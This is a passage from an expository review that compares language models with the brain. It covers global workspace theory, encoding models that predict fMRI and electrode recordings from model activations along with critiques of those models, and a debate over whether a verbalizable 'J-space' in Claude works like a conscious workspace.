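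A weaker version of the theory is more plausible. Stimulating the lip or tongue area of the motor cortex can slightly change how well people identify sounds in noise, so motor activity may help when speech is unclear. Hickok, Houde and Rong (2011), in *Sensorimotor Integration in Speech Processing*, treat the effects of hearing and speaking on each other as parts of one system. In such a system, hearing and speaking can each help the other without being essential to it.

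### The global neuronal workspace

Much of the processing described so far can happen without awareness. In the attentional blink, people often miss a word that appears a few tenths of a second after another target in a rapid stream. The missed word can still produce an N400, so the brain has processed something about its meaning even though the person can't report it.

The global neuronal workspace theory tries to explain how information becomes conscious. Bernard Baars proposed the original psychological theory, and Stanislas Dehaene, Jean-Pierre Changeux, Lionel Naccache and others developed a version based on neurons. The theory holds that many specialised processes run in parallel without awareness, and that information becomes conscious when neurons with long connections, especially in prefrontal and parietal cortex, broadcast it across the brain. The person can then name it, remember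 it or use it in a decision.

The workspace has a very limited capacity because active content suppresses its competitors. This would explain the attentional blink and the delay when people have to make two quick decisions at once. Xie and Alanwar also cite estimates that human behaviour conveys only about 10 bits per second, compared with about a billion from the senses. So there must be a bottleneck somewhere, though the figures don't show that it is a workspace.

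The theory also predicts that access is sudden. Once a signal is strong enough, feedback between distant areas should sustain and amplify it, a process called ignition. In experiments on the attentional blink, early visual responses to seen and missed words are similar, but brain activity begins to diverge strongly at around 250 to 300 ms. In other experiments, a word flashes for a few hundredths of a second between distracting patterns. Unseen words activate visual areas, but seen words also activate a wide frontal and parietal network.

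People usually have to report what they saw, which may confound the results. One late brain wave that researchers once took as a sign of ignition largely disappears when people see a stimulus but have no task. Some of the frontal activity may therefore reflect preparing a report rather than becoming aware of the stimulus.

Rival theories place less weight on the frontal lobes. Recurrent processing theory holds that feedback within sensory areas is enough for conscious experience. Integrated information theory links experience to how a system's parts affect one another, mainly at the back of the cortex. Higher-order theories hold that a state becomes conscious when the brain represents itself as being in that state.

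In 2025 the Cogitate Consortium published a test of the workspace theory against integrated information theory, using predictions that supporters of both had agreed on in advance. The 256 participants viewed images for 0.5 to 1.5 seconds each. Prefrontal activity carried information about an image's category, as the workspace theory predicted, but much less about some of its other visible properties. The workspace theory also predicted a second ignition when the image disappeared, but the researchers mostly didn't find one. One of integrated information theory's main predictions also failed, because the back of the cortex didn't show the expected sustained synchrony.

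The workspace theory is still a leading account, but neuroscientists have reached no consensus on it. The evidence is stronger for its claim about how information becomes available for report and reasoning than for its claim that conscious experience consists of this availability.

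## Predicting brain activity from model representations

Researchers can give a person and a language model the same sentence and record the activity in both. An encoding model is a regression that predicts the recorded brain activity from the language model's activations. Xie and Alanwar call language models the best current models of the human language network, and much of the case for this comes from such predictions. The predictions are often good, but researchers disagree about what they show.

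### Fitting and scoring an encoding model

Building an encoding model takes four steps:

1. Run the language model on the words the person heard or said, and save the activation at one layer for each word.
2. Match each activation to the brain activity it should predict. fMRI responses lag by seconds, so researchers let each activation predict activity at several delays. With electrodes, they fit a separate encoding model for each moment before or after the word.
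3. Use part of the data to find weights that turn activations into brain activity.
4. Predict the rest of the data and correlate the predictions with the recordings.

The third step usually uses ridge regression. If each row of $X$ is an activation and each row of $Y$ is the matching brain activity, the weights $W$ are those that minimise

$$\lVert Y - XW \rVert^2 + \lambda \lVert W \rVert^2$$

The first term measures the errors, and the second penalises large weights. An activation has thousands of numbers, so without the penalty the regression could fit the noise in the training data.

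As a small example, let activations have two numbers and record one patch of cortex. In training, "soup" has the activation $(3, 0)$ and a response of 6, and "idea" has $(0, 1)$ and a response of 2. With no penalty, both weights would be 2. With $\lambda = 1$, they are

$$w_1 = \frac{3 \times 6}{3^2 + 1} = 1.8, \qquad w_2 = \frac{1 \times 2}{1^2 + 1} = 1$$

The penalty halves the second weight because there was little training data for the second number. For three new words with activations $(2, 0)$, $(1, 1)$ and $(0, 2)$, the encoding model predicts 3.6, 2.8 and 2. If the recorded responses are 4, 2 and 3, the correlation is 0.5. Researchers average such correlations over many locations and often call the result a brain score.

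Even a perfect model could not reach a correlation of 1, because part of every recording is noise. Researchers usually estimate the best possible score, called the noise ceiling, by presenting the same sentences twice. Suppose a quarter of the variance in a response comes from the sentence and the rest is noise. The two recordings then correlate at 0.25, but a perfect prediction of the sentence's effect would correlate at 0.5 with either one. Dividing a raw score of 0.25 by 0.25 gives a normalised score of 100%, while dividing it by 0.5 gives 50%, so normalised scores from different studies may not be comparable.

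Normalised scores can also sound more impressive than the raw correlations. *Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (Parra, 2025) divides its correlations by a ceiling of 0.32 and reports a top score of 0.65. If that figure is normalised, as the method implies, the raw correlation was about 0.21. This kind of ceiling isn't available for free conversation because people don't repeat the same exchange. The main results of the conversation studies are therefore raw correlations.

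### Conversations in the scanner

Most encoding studies have participants read or listen. For *What Shapes Brain Alignment of Large Language Models during Dialogue?* (October 2026), Nakagi, Chiba and Kishino used fMRI recordings of seven Japanese speakers who chatted from inside the scanner with someone outside it. Each participant had three sessions of 7 to 11 conversations, each about seven minutes long. The researchers trained the encoding models on two sessions and tested them on the third.

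The study used three language models tuned for Japanese, with 8 to 21 billion parameters. For each second of conversation, each model received the current words and up to 32 seconds of earlier dialogue, and the study used the model's activation at the last token. One encoding model predicted brain activity from the participant's own words, and another from the partner's.

In all three language models, scores rose through the early layers and peaked at intermediate ones for both speaking and listening. More context also raised the scores. Speaking and listening differed mainly in which brain areas had high scores across layers. During speaking, these were sensorimotor areas and the angular gyrus, a parietal area involved in word meaning. During listening, they were the primary auditory cortex and the superior temporal gyrus. In the primary auditory cortex, listening scores rose again near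 the output layers.

The middle layers may predict brain activity best for reasons other than working like the cortex. Nakagi and colleagues tried to explain the pattern with intrinsic dimension, an estimate of how many dimensions the activations vary along. Across layers, intrinsic dimension rose and fell closely with the brain scores whenever the model had at least four seconds of context. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because two smooth curves that both peak in the middle will correlate strongly even if they are unrelated.

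*Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) reports a conflicting result from people listening to stories in Mandarin, English and French. Neither intrinsic dimension nor surprisal (how unexpected each word is) reproduced the pattern of scores across layers. Scores don't always peak at intermediate layers, either. In Parra's study of sentence reading, most models that predict the next word had their highest scores in the final layers. Parra averaged activations over all the tokens in a sentence, whereas Nakagi and colleagues used only the last token, which may explain part of the difference.

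To find out what information the scores depend on, Nakagi and colleagues removed one kind at a time from the activations and refitted the encoding models. Their method removes whatever a linear probe could use to recover a property. At layer 13 of the 32-layer Llama-3.1-Swallow, the average score fell by these amounts:

| Information removed | Speaking | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Number of phrases in that second | 8% | 8% |
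| Which of 1,000 common words occurred | 42% | 34% |
| Parts of speech | 29% | 30% |
| Dialogue acts, such as asking a question | 26% | 31% |

Word identity mattered most, especially for speaking. At the first layer, removing it lowered the score by 86% for speaking and 79% for listening, so the middle layers must contain something predictive besides common words. The amount is uncertain because rarer words and information that a linear probe can't read would survive the removal. In the other two models, removing word identity from middle layers lowered the score by between 41% and 70%.

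The rows are also not quite comparable, because the word labels have 1,000 dimensions and the phrase counts have six, so removing the words can take out much more of the activation. Removing the same number of random dimensions would show how much of the drop comes from the number of dimensions alone. The properties also overlap, since an utterance that only shows the speaker is listening tends to be short.

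The researchers partly addressed the overlap by removing the simpler properties first and measuring what each further property added. Phrase count then mattered most around the sensorimotor areas during speaking and in auditory areas during listening. This probably has little to do with language, since a second with many phrases also has a lot of mouth movement or sound. Words mattered most over much of the temporal, parietal and frontal lobes, and dialogue acts tended to matter in frontal areas.

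### From the speaker's brain to the listener's

If the same model activations predict brain activity in both speakers and listeners, they can also link activity in the two brains. In *A shared model-based linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts*, Zada, Goldstein and colleagues (2024) used electrodes on the surface of the brain (electrocorticography) to record five pairs of epilepsy patients talking face to face. About half of the words occurred only once in a conversation, so the encoding models couldn't simply memorise a response to each word.

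The researchers used activations from GPT-2 and fitted a separate encoding model for each electrode and time offset, from four seconds before a word to four seconds after it. Predictions were best about 250 ms before the word in the speaker and about 250 ms after it began in the listener. The weights fitted to the speaker's activity also predicted the listener's, with the speaker's activity coming first. An earlier version of the study, *A shared linguistic space for transmitting our thoughts from brain to brain* (Zada, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), reports the best match at 425 ms before the word in the speaker and 125 ms after it in the listener.

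Two people's brain activity can also match because they hear the same noise or see each other's gestures. Correlating the two recordings directly can't separate these causes, and in this study the correlations were high at many time offsets. Predictions made through GPT-2 can reflect only what is in the transcript or correlated with it, and they were specific to the time of each word.

Zada and colleagues also compared GPT-2's activations with simpler descriptions of the words. A fixed vector for each word, which is the same for "cold" weather and a "cold" person, predicted the link between the brains less well. So did parts of speech with grammatical relations, and the movements needed to make the sounds. Adding these grammatical and articulatory features to GPT-2's activations barely improved predictions within each brain. In the earlier version of the paper, an untrained GPT-2 did much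 worse than the trained one, and random vectors scored close to zero.

These comparisons rule out the simple explanations that any large set of numbers would work or that word identity alone is enough. They don't show that the speaker and listener represent a word with the same pattern of activity. For the main result, the researchers averaged over electrodes before comparing the brains, so a match could come from overall activity rising and falling with the same properties of the words. They also found links between particular regions, but these varied with the pair of regions and the timing.

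Zada and colleagues measured the overlap within each brain more directly in their fMRI study of 30 pairs. They fitted one encoding model with separate weights for speaking and listening, and another that used the same weights for both. If a location responds to food words during listening and to movement words during speaking, only the first model can predict both responses. Across eleven areas, the researchers attribute 80% of the performance to shared weights. The shared portion was smallest in early auditory and sensorimotor areas, as we would expect from areas that process sound and control the mouth.

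This study controlled for sound, speech sounds and word rate, which addresses some of the problems in the dialogue study. The shared weights still apply to patches of cortex, not single neurons.

The same participants also listened to a 13-minute story. Encoding models trained on the story predicted brain activity during conversation, but models trained on conversation performed 41% better for listening and 49% better for speaking. A score from passive listening may therefore miss much of what the brain does in dialogue.

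Zada and colleagues speculate that language models fit both tasks because next-token prediction makes them represent input in a form useful for producing output. This is plausible because the same layers process input and produce output. Their comparison doesn't test the idea, though, since a fair test would need a model trained only to understand text, matched in size and training data. Their group's electrode study also got its core results with BERT, which fills in masked words instead of continuing a text, so next-token prediction doesn't seem to be essential.

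### From sound to words and back

GPT-2 receives text, which leaves out how the words sounded. *A unified acoustic-to-speech-to-language embedding space captures the neural basis* (Goldstein, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore used Whisper, a model that transcribes speech. Its encoder processes the sound, and its decoder produces the text. The study took acoustic vectors from the encoder's input, speech vectors from the encoder's last layer, and language vectors from the decoder.

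The researchers used electrodes to record four epilepsy patients around the clock during hospital stays. The patients' conversations with family, friends and staff contained about 520,000 words and lasted about 100 hours in total, half of it speaking and half listening. Correlations between predicted and recorded brain activity reached 0.50 at the best electrodes on conversations held out from training. The result hardly changed when the researchers trained on a quarter of the data.

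The speech vectors did better in the superior temporal gyrus and motor areas, and the language vectors did better in the inferior frontal and angular gyri. There was no sharp division, because many electrodes were predictable from either. The timing also differed between speaking and listening:

| | Speaking | Listening |
|---|---|---|
| Language vectors, inferior frontal gyrus | About 500 ms before the word | About 250 ms after it begins |
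| Speech vectors | About 200 ms before, in motor areas | About 50 ms after, in the superior temporal gyrus |

The researchers also cut words into 20 ms pieces and used each piece to predict brain activity. During listening, later pieces best predicted brain activity at later times, as expected if the brain processes sound as it arrives. Before a speaker said a word, all the pieces predicted it best at about the same time, 300 ms beforehand, so the brain seems to have the whole word ready by then. After the word began, speakers showed the shifting pattern too, presumably because they heard themselves.

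Goldstein and colleagues describe Whisper as a unified framework for speaking and listening, although it only turns sound into text. It doesn't plan words or control a mouth, and its decoder can't influence its encoder. Its vectors still predict brain activity during speaking, but in the reverse of the order in which Whisper computes them. That order must come from the brain recordings, since Whisper has no process that runs in that direction. Whisper contains information that is also present in a speaker's brain, but it can't be producing that information the way the speaker does.

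### Predictions from paraphrases and pictures

A model might still need to represent the sentence roughly as the language cortex does, including its wording, to score highly. Saha, Li and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Modeling the Language Cortex with Form-Independent and Enriched Representations of Sentence Meaning*. Participants read a sentence in a scanner, and the researchers predicted their brain activity from models that had seen only paraphrases of the sentence or only pictures of it.

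One study generated 70 paraphrases of each sentence and averaged the language model's activations across them to predict brain activity. Averages over five or fewer paraphrases gave worse predictions than the original sentence. Averaging more paraphrases narrowed the gap and sometimes gave better predictions than the original, mainly with stronger models and with detailed, concrete sentences.

An image generator made 100 images from each sentence, and vision models processed them. Averaging more images again improved the predictions, and some vision models predicted brain activity better than some language models did. They predicted it well even when each main word had its own separate images. For "The boy is eating pancakes", this means averaging pictures of a boy with pictures of pancakes, which can't show who is eating what.

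The image generator took the sentence as input, so its pictures could have contained information from a language model's representation. A second dataset helps address this concern because its participants read captions of real photographs. Vision models that processed one original photograph still predicted activity in the language network while people read the caption, and some were competitive with language models.

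Paraphrases with added background, which might mention maple syrup for "I had a pancake", did better still. On one dataset of short passages, they predicted brain activity better than the original sentences did. Saha and colleagues conclude that the language cortex represents more associations than language models do. Their choice of layer could also explain the result. They used activations from the second-to-last layer, which in many models is already specialised for predicting the next token, so adding background may partly restore information that a middle layer would have contained. Repeating the comparison with each model's best layer would show whether the advantage remains.

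The benefits mostly disappeared on a dataset of six-word sentences, some of them abstract, where the exact wording was the best predictor. The participants' brain activity therefore seems to reflect both content and form. These results also show that a high score is not enough to infer language-like processing in a model, because a vision model with no grammar can predict activity in language cortex fairly well if it represents what the sentence is about.

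### Do the scores survive controls?

Part of a brain score may have even less to do with language. *What Are Large Language Models Mapping to in the Brain?* (Feghhi, Hadidi and colleagues, 2024) argues against relying too heavily on these scores. The general worry is that an encoding model will use anything in the activations that tracks the recordings, including properties that are irrelevant to any theory of language.

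Time is the most obvious of these. Brain signals drift slowly, so recordings made close together resemble each other. Suppose participants read two passages of four sentences each, and their responses are near 5 in the first and near 1 in the second. If the researcher picks test sentences at random, most will have neighbours in the training data. A feature that only identifies a sentence's passage will then predict the responses almost perfectly. A language model's activations contain such a feature, because sentences in one passage share a topic. Keeping whole passages or conversations together when splitting the data removes most of this problem. Nakagi and colleagues held out whole sessions, and both electrode studies held out continuous stretches of conversation.

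Sentence length and position in the passage can cause a similar problem, since both affect brain activity and are easy to recover from a model's activations. Researchers can correct for this by first predicting the recordings from these simple features, then counting only the improvement from adding the language model's activations.

Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, applied a much stricter set of tests to three datasets of electrode and MEG recordings. To count as aligned, a model had to meet four conditions:

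- Its activations predict the recordings better than simple features and better than the best of eight controls.
- It matches different parts of the brain in the same pattern as another brain recording does.
- Removing a proposed mechanism from its activations harms the matching predictions in particular.
- Its scores are meaningful relative to how well brain recordings predict each other.

The controls included random vectors, random vectors that drift like brain signals, and the real activations shifted in time. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the four conditions. The method can detect a real effect, since an artificial signal that Jia planted passed all four. Real brain recordings from one dataset also passed the second condition when Jia used them in place of the model's activations.

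This is a useful warning against counting any positive score as alignment, but it isn't strong evidence against the other studies. Of 414 comparisons for the first condition, only 35 had a positive correlation before any controls, so in most cases there was no good prediction for the controls to explain away. Goldstein and colleagues, with far more speech per person, got correlations of up to 0.50. In addition, about nine in ten of Jia's comparisons came from a single MEG dataset.

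The controls are uneven, too. One replaces a layer with another layer of the same model, and another processes each sentence without the earlier ones, so both keep most of the information about words. A model that scores lower than these controls may still predict brain activity well, but not because of the particular layer or the earlier context. The best of eight noisy scores will also tend to be high by chance. In one of the other datasets, even one person's brain recordings failed as a model of another's, so a language model's failure on the same test shows very little. Jia claims only that prediction scores are not enough to show that language models align with brains, not that they never can.

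Parra's study offers evidence against a different objection, that any transformer with enough dimensions would score as well. It compared 19 text models using fMRI recordings from six people who read 243 sentences. Compressing each recording to 50 dimensions left the main results intact, so they don't depend on the huge number of measurements. The match with brain activity disappeared for three models that had a similar architecture and training objective but had learned from proteins instead of text.

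Together with the random vectors and untrained GPT-2 in Zada and colleagues' study, this is good evidence that training on language matters. The worry about topics remains, because if the training and test data contain sentences from the same passage, a text model could gain from representing their shared topic, which a protein model can't do. The pictures in Saha and colleagues' study also complicate the word "specific" in Parra's title, because training on images can produce a good score too, provided the images show what the sentence describes.

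Parra also removed the information about word order from the text models, and scores fell by up to 0.4. The match may depend on sentence structure, or the models may only have malfunctioned because they had never run without that information. Shuffling the words in the input would disrupt the models less, although it would also change the meaning.

### Why a good prediction doesn't show a shared mechanism

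Better controls can show that a score reflects linguistic information, but not how either system computed it. Let $z$ be a list of facts about the current word and its context. Suppose a layer stores these facts as $h = Bz$, and a patch of cortex responds with $y = a \cdot z$. If $B$ loses no information, some matrix $B^{+}$ recovers $z$ from $h$, and

$$y = a \cdot z = a \cdot B^{+} h$$

A linear encoding model can then predict the response perfectly, even if the language model and the brain compute $z$ by different steps. For instance, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a person may add 36 and 59 differently, but both end up representing 95, and a regression could predict the person's brain activity from the model's representations because of that shared result alone.

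A low score is also weak evidence about mechanism, because two systems might follow the same steps but store the results in formats that no linear map connects.

A peak in prediction accuracy at a particular layer shows where information that predicts brain activity is easiest to extract with a linear map. Like a linear probe's accuracy, it doesn't show that the model uses this information there. In Claude, for example, an encoding model could get a high score almost entirely from the part of the activations outside the J-space.

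Researchers could test whether the brain-prediction score is related to what an open model uses by removing directions that the model's answers depend on, and comparing the effect with that of removing equally large ones that its answers don't depend on. If the first removal harmed the brain predictions much more, the score would at least be related to what the model uses. To compare the computations themselves, researchers would need sentences for which two proposed mechanisms reach the same final meaning through different intermediate steps. They could then use recordings with millisecond timing to find which steps occur in the brain, and interventions to find which occur in the model.

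## Where language models and the cortex differ

Good brain-prediction scores don't show that a language model and a brain work alike, so we also have to compare their mechanisms. Much of that comparison is about the global neuronal workspace, because Gurnee and colleagues argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that the J-space plays a similar role in Claude.

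### Loops and layers

In the cortex, later areas send activity back to earlier ones, and these loops can sustain a thought for an indefinite number of cycles. A transformer computes each token in one pass through a fixed number of layers. The difference is smaller than it looks, because a stack of layers can do the work of a loop for a limited number of steps. Suppose a loop repeatedly applies the rule

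$$s_{t+1} = 2s_t - 0.5$$

and cuts off the result at 0 and 1. A signal that starts at 0.6 grows to 0.7, 0.9 and then 1, while one that starts at 0.4 shrinks to 0.3, 0.1 and then 0. Three layers that each apply the rule once give the same results. Gurnee and colleagues point out that separate layers can even do more than a loop of the same length, because each layer can have its own weights.

But the model's stack of layers ends, whereas the loop can hold the signal at 1 for as long as the brain needs it. The model can continue only by writing a token and reading it back. Gurnee and colleagues suggest we could treat this process as part of the workspace. On that view, the model could think for any number of steps, but its computation would have to pass through the bottleneck of a written token at regular intervals.

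Recurrent processing theory holds that conscious experience requires feedback, so extra depth would not substitute for it. Gurnee and colleagues reply that the theory is motivated mainly by people's need to process a stimulus for some minimum time before they can report it. The number of processing steps might matter, rather than how the system produces them. This is possible, but the brain gets its extra steps from feedback loops, so experiments on people can hardly separate the effect of feedback from the effect of more steps.

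Language models can also have loops. *The Ignition Index* (Rahbar, 2026) includes tests of Huginn-3.5B, an open model that runs the same block of layers repeatedly. The lack of recurrence is therefore a design choice in the standard transformer.

### Stored states and working memory

Human working memory holds about three or four items, and they fade within seconds. A transformer's stored keys and values don't fade, so the J-space doesn't have to keep its contents active from one token to the next. Gurnee and colleagues therefore expect those contents to change more abruptly than a person's thoughts.

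Some neuroscientists think that the brain, too, can store items without keeping neurons active. On their account, a temporary change in the connections between neurons holds an item until a cue brings it back. This resembles attention mathematically. Suppose the connections store each item as a value $v_i$ multiplied by a key $k_i$, and add all the items together in one matrix $M$. A cue $q$ then retrieves

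$$Mq = \Big(\sum_i v_i k_i^{\top}\Big)q = \sum_i (k_i \cdot q)\,v_i$$

This is a sum of the values, weighted by how well each key matches the cue. An attention head computes the same kind of sum but first applies a softmax to the weights.

The capacities are very different, though. If each key has two numbers, the matrix can hold items with the keys $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ without interference. After it stores a third item with the key $(0.6, 0.8)$, cueing the first also brings back 0.6 of the third. A transformer keeps each key and value separately, so its store grows with the text, and the softmax can suppress weak matches.

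Claude lacks episodic memory, the lasting memory of particular events, because a conversation doesn't change its weights. Software can save notes and insert them into a later prompt, but the model processes them as it would notes about anyone else's conversation.

### Words, senses and movements

A language model's input and output are both tokens, while the brain has to turn sights and sounds into movements, which it represents very differently from sights and sounds. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this could explain why the J-space consists of words. When input and output share a vocabulary, the simplest solution may be to use it in between as well. A model can act only by producing tokens, so keeping intermediate results in a similar form is also convenient. Human thought includes images and intended movements as well as words.

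The contrast may partly come from the method. The J-lens finds only directions linked to tokens, so it would show only words even if Claude's workspace also contained spatial layouts that no token names. Gurnee and colleagues' explanation predicts that models that generate images could develop a visual part of the workspace.

Researchers could also test whether the form of the output shapes the workspace by studying robot policies, models that take in images and instructions and output actions. Xie and Alanwar ran experiments on two such policies. A researcher could build a lens from the effects of a policy's activations on its actions. If the form of the output does shape the workspace, this lens should find directions for movements, and the model should also use those directions when it plans.

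### Shared units and specialised cells

The workspace theory predicts neurons with long fibres, concentrated in the prefrontal cortex and other areas that combine information. The J-space consists of directions in the residual stream, which also carries everything else, so it has no units of its own. In their part of the commentary, Dehaene and Naccache say the brain's physical limits probably favoured dedicated cells. This is plausible because a distant brain area can read a signal only if a fibre carries it there, whereas every layer of a transformer reads the whole stream. They also cite prefrontal recordings that suggest overlapping codes in the brain, so the difference may prove smaller as researchers record from more neurons.

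The lack of clear modules is a bigger problem for the analogy. In the theory, the brain has many specialised processors that work largely on their own, and the workspace connects them. Gurnee and colleagues report no evidence that the rest of Claude consists of separate modules. *Probing the "Conscious" Mind* (2026) describes other researchers' proposal for a system closer to the theory, in which a shared workspace connects separately trained vision and language networks.

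### A body, a self and a brain at rest

Claude has no body in a particular place and no bodily signals of pleasure or pain. Xie and Alanwar describe arguments that a model can refer to things without having a body. They also point out that people born blind learn from language most of what sighted people know about how animals look, although they learn colour least well. This helps explain how a model can have useful concepts of things it has never sensed. But on theories that tie consciousness to keeping a living body in good condition, knowledge about bodies isn't enough for consciousness.

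The brain is active even when a person has no task, and sleep, anaesthesia and injury disrupt the patterns of this activity. Claude computes nothing until a program gives it text. If a user asks Claude to narrate its stream of consciousness, it can produce a long text from very little input, which Dehaene and Naccache consider a partial analogy to mind wandering. The analogy is loose because the program still has to request every token.

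Gurnee and colleagues add that the base model already has a J-space but doesn't seem to have a consistent point of view, which it gains from later training as an assistant. In people, conscious access and a sense of self rarely occur separately, except perhaps in some drug-induced or meditative states.

### Mixing two countries

To look for something like the brain's ignition, the sudden entry of content into the workspace, Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit", followed by a country. They replaced the country's embedding with a mixture of two:

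$$e = (1-\alpha)\,e_B + \alpha\,e_A$$

They used 16 pairs of countries and 40 sentences. For each combination, they raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 1 and recorded the activation at the mixed token in every layer. They then measured where this activation, $h_\alpha$, lay between the activations for the two pure names, $h_0$ and $h_1$:

$$p = \frac{(h_\alpha - h_0)\cdot(h_1 - h_0)}{\lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert^2}$$

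For example, if $h_0 = (0, 0)$, $h_1 = (4, 0)$ and $h_\alpha = (1, 2)$, then $p$ is 0.25, so the activation is a quarter of the way from country B to country A.

In the early layers, $p$ rose smoothly with $\alpha$. From about 38% of the model's depth, it stayed near 0 or 1 and switched sharply at a threshold. The J-lens readouts also changed at this depth. When the input was clear, the countries began to appear in the lens a few layers into the model, but with the most ambiguous mixtures, one of them appeared only by about 38% of the depth.

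The change took place over multiple layers. Gurnee and colleagues measured the range of $\alpha$ over which $p$ went from 10% to 90%, and this range narrowed steeply between about 21% and 42% of the model's depth. The range was somewhat narrower, and stopped narrowing earlier, for the part of the activation along the two countries' J-lens vectors than for the part outside the J-space.

An average $p$ of 0.5 could mean that every activation lies halfway between the two countries, or that half lie near one country and half near the other. At the most ambiguous mixture, activations in the early layers lay halfway between. About halfway through the model, most $p$ values for the J-space part were near 0 or 1, while many for the rest were still near 0.5. Somewhat deeper, the values for both parts had split into groups near 0 and 1.

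The threshold and the split both resemble ignition, but experiments on people usually vary the strength of a stimulus, and on some trials the person doesn't notice it at all. Here some country was always present, so the experiment tests how the model chooses between two interpretations. It gives little evidence about whether a weak stimulus would enter the workspace.

The split also has a different source in Claude than in the brain. In the brain, the same stimulus at the threshold of awareness can produce a strong response on one trial and a weak one on the next. A transformer given the same input computes the same activations, apart from rounding errors, so Claude's split must come from differences between sentences and between pairs of countries. Some sentences probably favour one country over the other.

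Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist who studies theories of consciousness, argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall* (2026) that "ignition" here may simply mean that the model commits to an interpretation. Claude is never trained on mixed embeddings, so it may treat one as a distorted version of the nearest country name, much as it would treat a misspelt word. Ordinary layers can produce a sharp threshold in this way without any feedback or broadcasting. With the rule $2s - 0.5$, each layer halves the range of inputs that give an intermediate result.

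Researchers could test this explanation by mixing two inputs that differ only in something Claude processes automatically, such as the length of a line. If the resulting activations settled just as sharply outside the J-space, the effect would probably be a general property of the network.

Dehaene and Naccache suggest showing a model an image at increasing contrast, which would match the brain experiments more closely. If ignition occurs, the J-space contents should switch on at a threshold while earlier layers respond gradually. Dehaene and Naccache say ignition still hasn't been fully demonstrated, though they added the country experiment to their commentary as a sign of all-or-none behaviour.

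Rahbar measured how abruptly a linear probe's accuracy rises from layer to layer. The method fits an S-shaped curve with steepness $\beta$, and most of the rise takes $4.39/\beta$ layers. The average $\beta$ was 113 with real labels and 12 with shuffled ones, which corresponds to 0.04 and 0.4 layers. Models have only whole layers, so these averages are weak evidence of how sudden the change is. Rahbar predicted steeper curves for stronger inputs and larger models, but the results confirmed neither prediction. The result for stronger inputs matters more, because brain researchers measure ignition by varying the strength of the stimulus.

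### Is the J-space a workspace?

Gurnee and colleagues claim that the J-space has many of the functions of a global workspace but only some of its architecture. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the neuronal version of global workspace theory, call the finding a landmark. They think the J-space meets the first of their two criteria for machine consciousness, that information becomes available for flexible use throughout the system, and they see only preliminary signs of the second, self-monitoring. They have a stake in the theory's success, but they also list most of the differences described above.

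Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long, who study possible consciousness in AI systems, are more cautious in their part of the commentary. They find strong evidence that Claude has a privileged set of representations that it can report and reason with. They are less sure that these representations form a unified stream, because different ones might become available through unrelated mechanisms, such as one for arithmetic and another for creative writing. The wide influence of J-lens vectors doesn't rule this out, since the lens selects directions with large effects. They would be more convinced of a unified stream if the same attention heads relayed nearly all of the J-space accurately.

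A full workspace would also have to meet four conditions, which they adapt from earlier work:

| Condition | Evidence in Claude |
|---|---|
| Specialised modules work in parallel | No clear modules found |
| The workspace has limited capacity | It holds few unrelated ideas at once, but the lens may miss some |
| Every module receives its contents | Many components read them, but "every module" has no clear meaning here |
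| Current contents affect what enters next | Intermediate results lead to later ones, but the entry mechanism is unknown |

Nanda takes no strong position on the analogy. He thinks it led to some useful predictions, but warns that it is easy to read too much into such a match in hindsight.

Hoel is much more critical. The J-lens starts from what a model could report, and the usual requirements for modules and feedback no longer apply. He argues that this leaves a theory of consciousness based only on reportability, and that no experiment could refute it because the prediction and the evidence come from the same source.

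This is a good objection to inferring consciousness from the J-space, but it is weaker against claims about the J-space's function, because the swap experiments could have failed. *Does the Workspace Do the Work?* (2026) makes the related point that removing a model's built-in workspace can show that the model depends on it, but not what information the workspace carries. Gurnee and colleagues provide stronger evidence because they swapped one concept for another and predicted the new answer.

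Hoel also describes an early analysis of open models in which the layers don't form three clear blocks. The blocks Nanda found in Qwen were also less distinct than Claude's, so the sharp boundaries may not be typical of language models.

Dehaene and Naccache propose several more tests, which neuroscientists already use on people:

- In the local–global test, a person hears sequences such as AAAAB. Even in sleep or a coma, the brain can learn which sound usually follows another. Predicting the final B requires a model of the whole sequence, which seems to depend on consciousness. They give no result for Claude.
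- In trace conditioning, a person learns that one stimulus predicts another. This can happen without awareness if the two overlap, but not if a second or two separates them. In a version for Claude, sequences that began with "violin" always ended with "river". In preliminary results, removing the J-space harmed the prediction when more words came in between, but not when the two were adjacent.
- In the inclusion/exclusion test, a person has to avoid a response that comes to mind automatically. Gurnee and colleagues used 63 prompts that implied something without naming it, such as a trip to the Louvre for France. Removing the implied concept's vector from the early workspace layers hardly affected Claude's ability to name it, but made Claude fail about five times as often when it had to avoid naming it.
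- Tests of error monitoring would check whether the J-space represents Claude's confidence, its mistakes and the limits of its knowledge. The appearance of "damn" after a failure to suppress a thought may be an example.

The trace conditioning result is surprising because attention can retrieve "violin" across any of these gaps. Perhaps the model needs the J-space to work out that the first word matters. But longer gaps may also make the task harder, so researchers should check whether the same ablation harms equally difficult predictions when the words are adjacent.

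### Access and experience

These tests all concern what the philosopher Ned Block called access consciousness, which means that information is available for reasoning, reporting and controlling action. Gurnee and colleagues take no position on whether Claude has phenomenal consciousness, which is subjective experience, or what it is like to be in a given state.

Dehaene and Naccache expect the question of experience to disappear once science has explained how the brain processes conscious information. Butlin and colleagues think the results make experience in language models modestly more likely, but they remain highly uncertain. They point out that researchers developed the workspace theory to explain the difference between conscious and unconscious states in people, so it may leave out conditions for experience that every person meets, such as having living cells or a body.

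Claude's own reports don't settle the question either. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions across the first third of the workspace layers while three Claude models described their experience. The models still wrote fluently, but their language became more detached and mechanical. Control changes of the same size didn't have this effect. The same shift occurred when the models described a fictional person opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years, so the J-space seems to support writing about experience in general.
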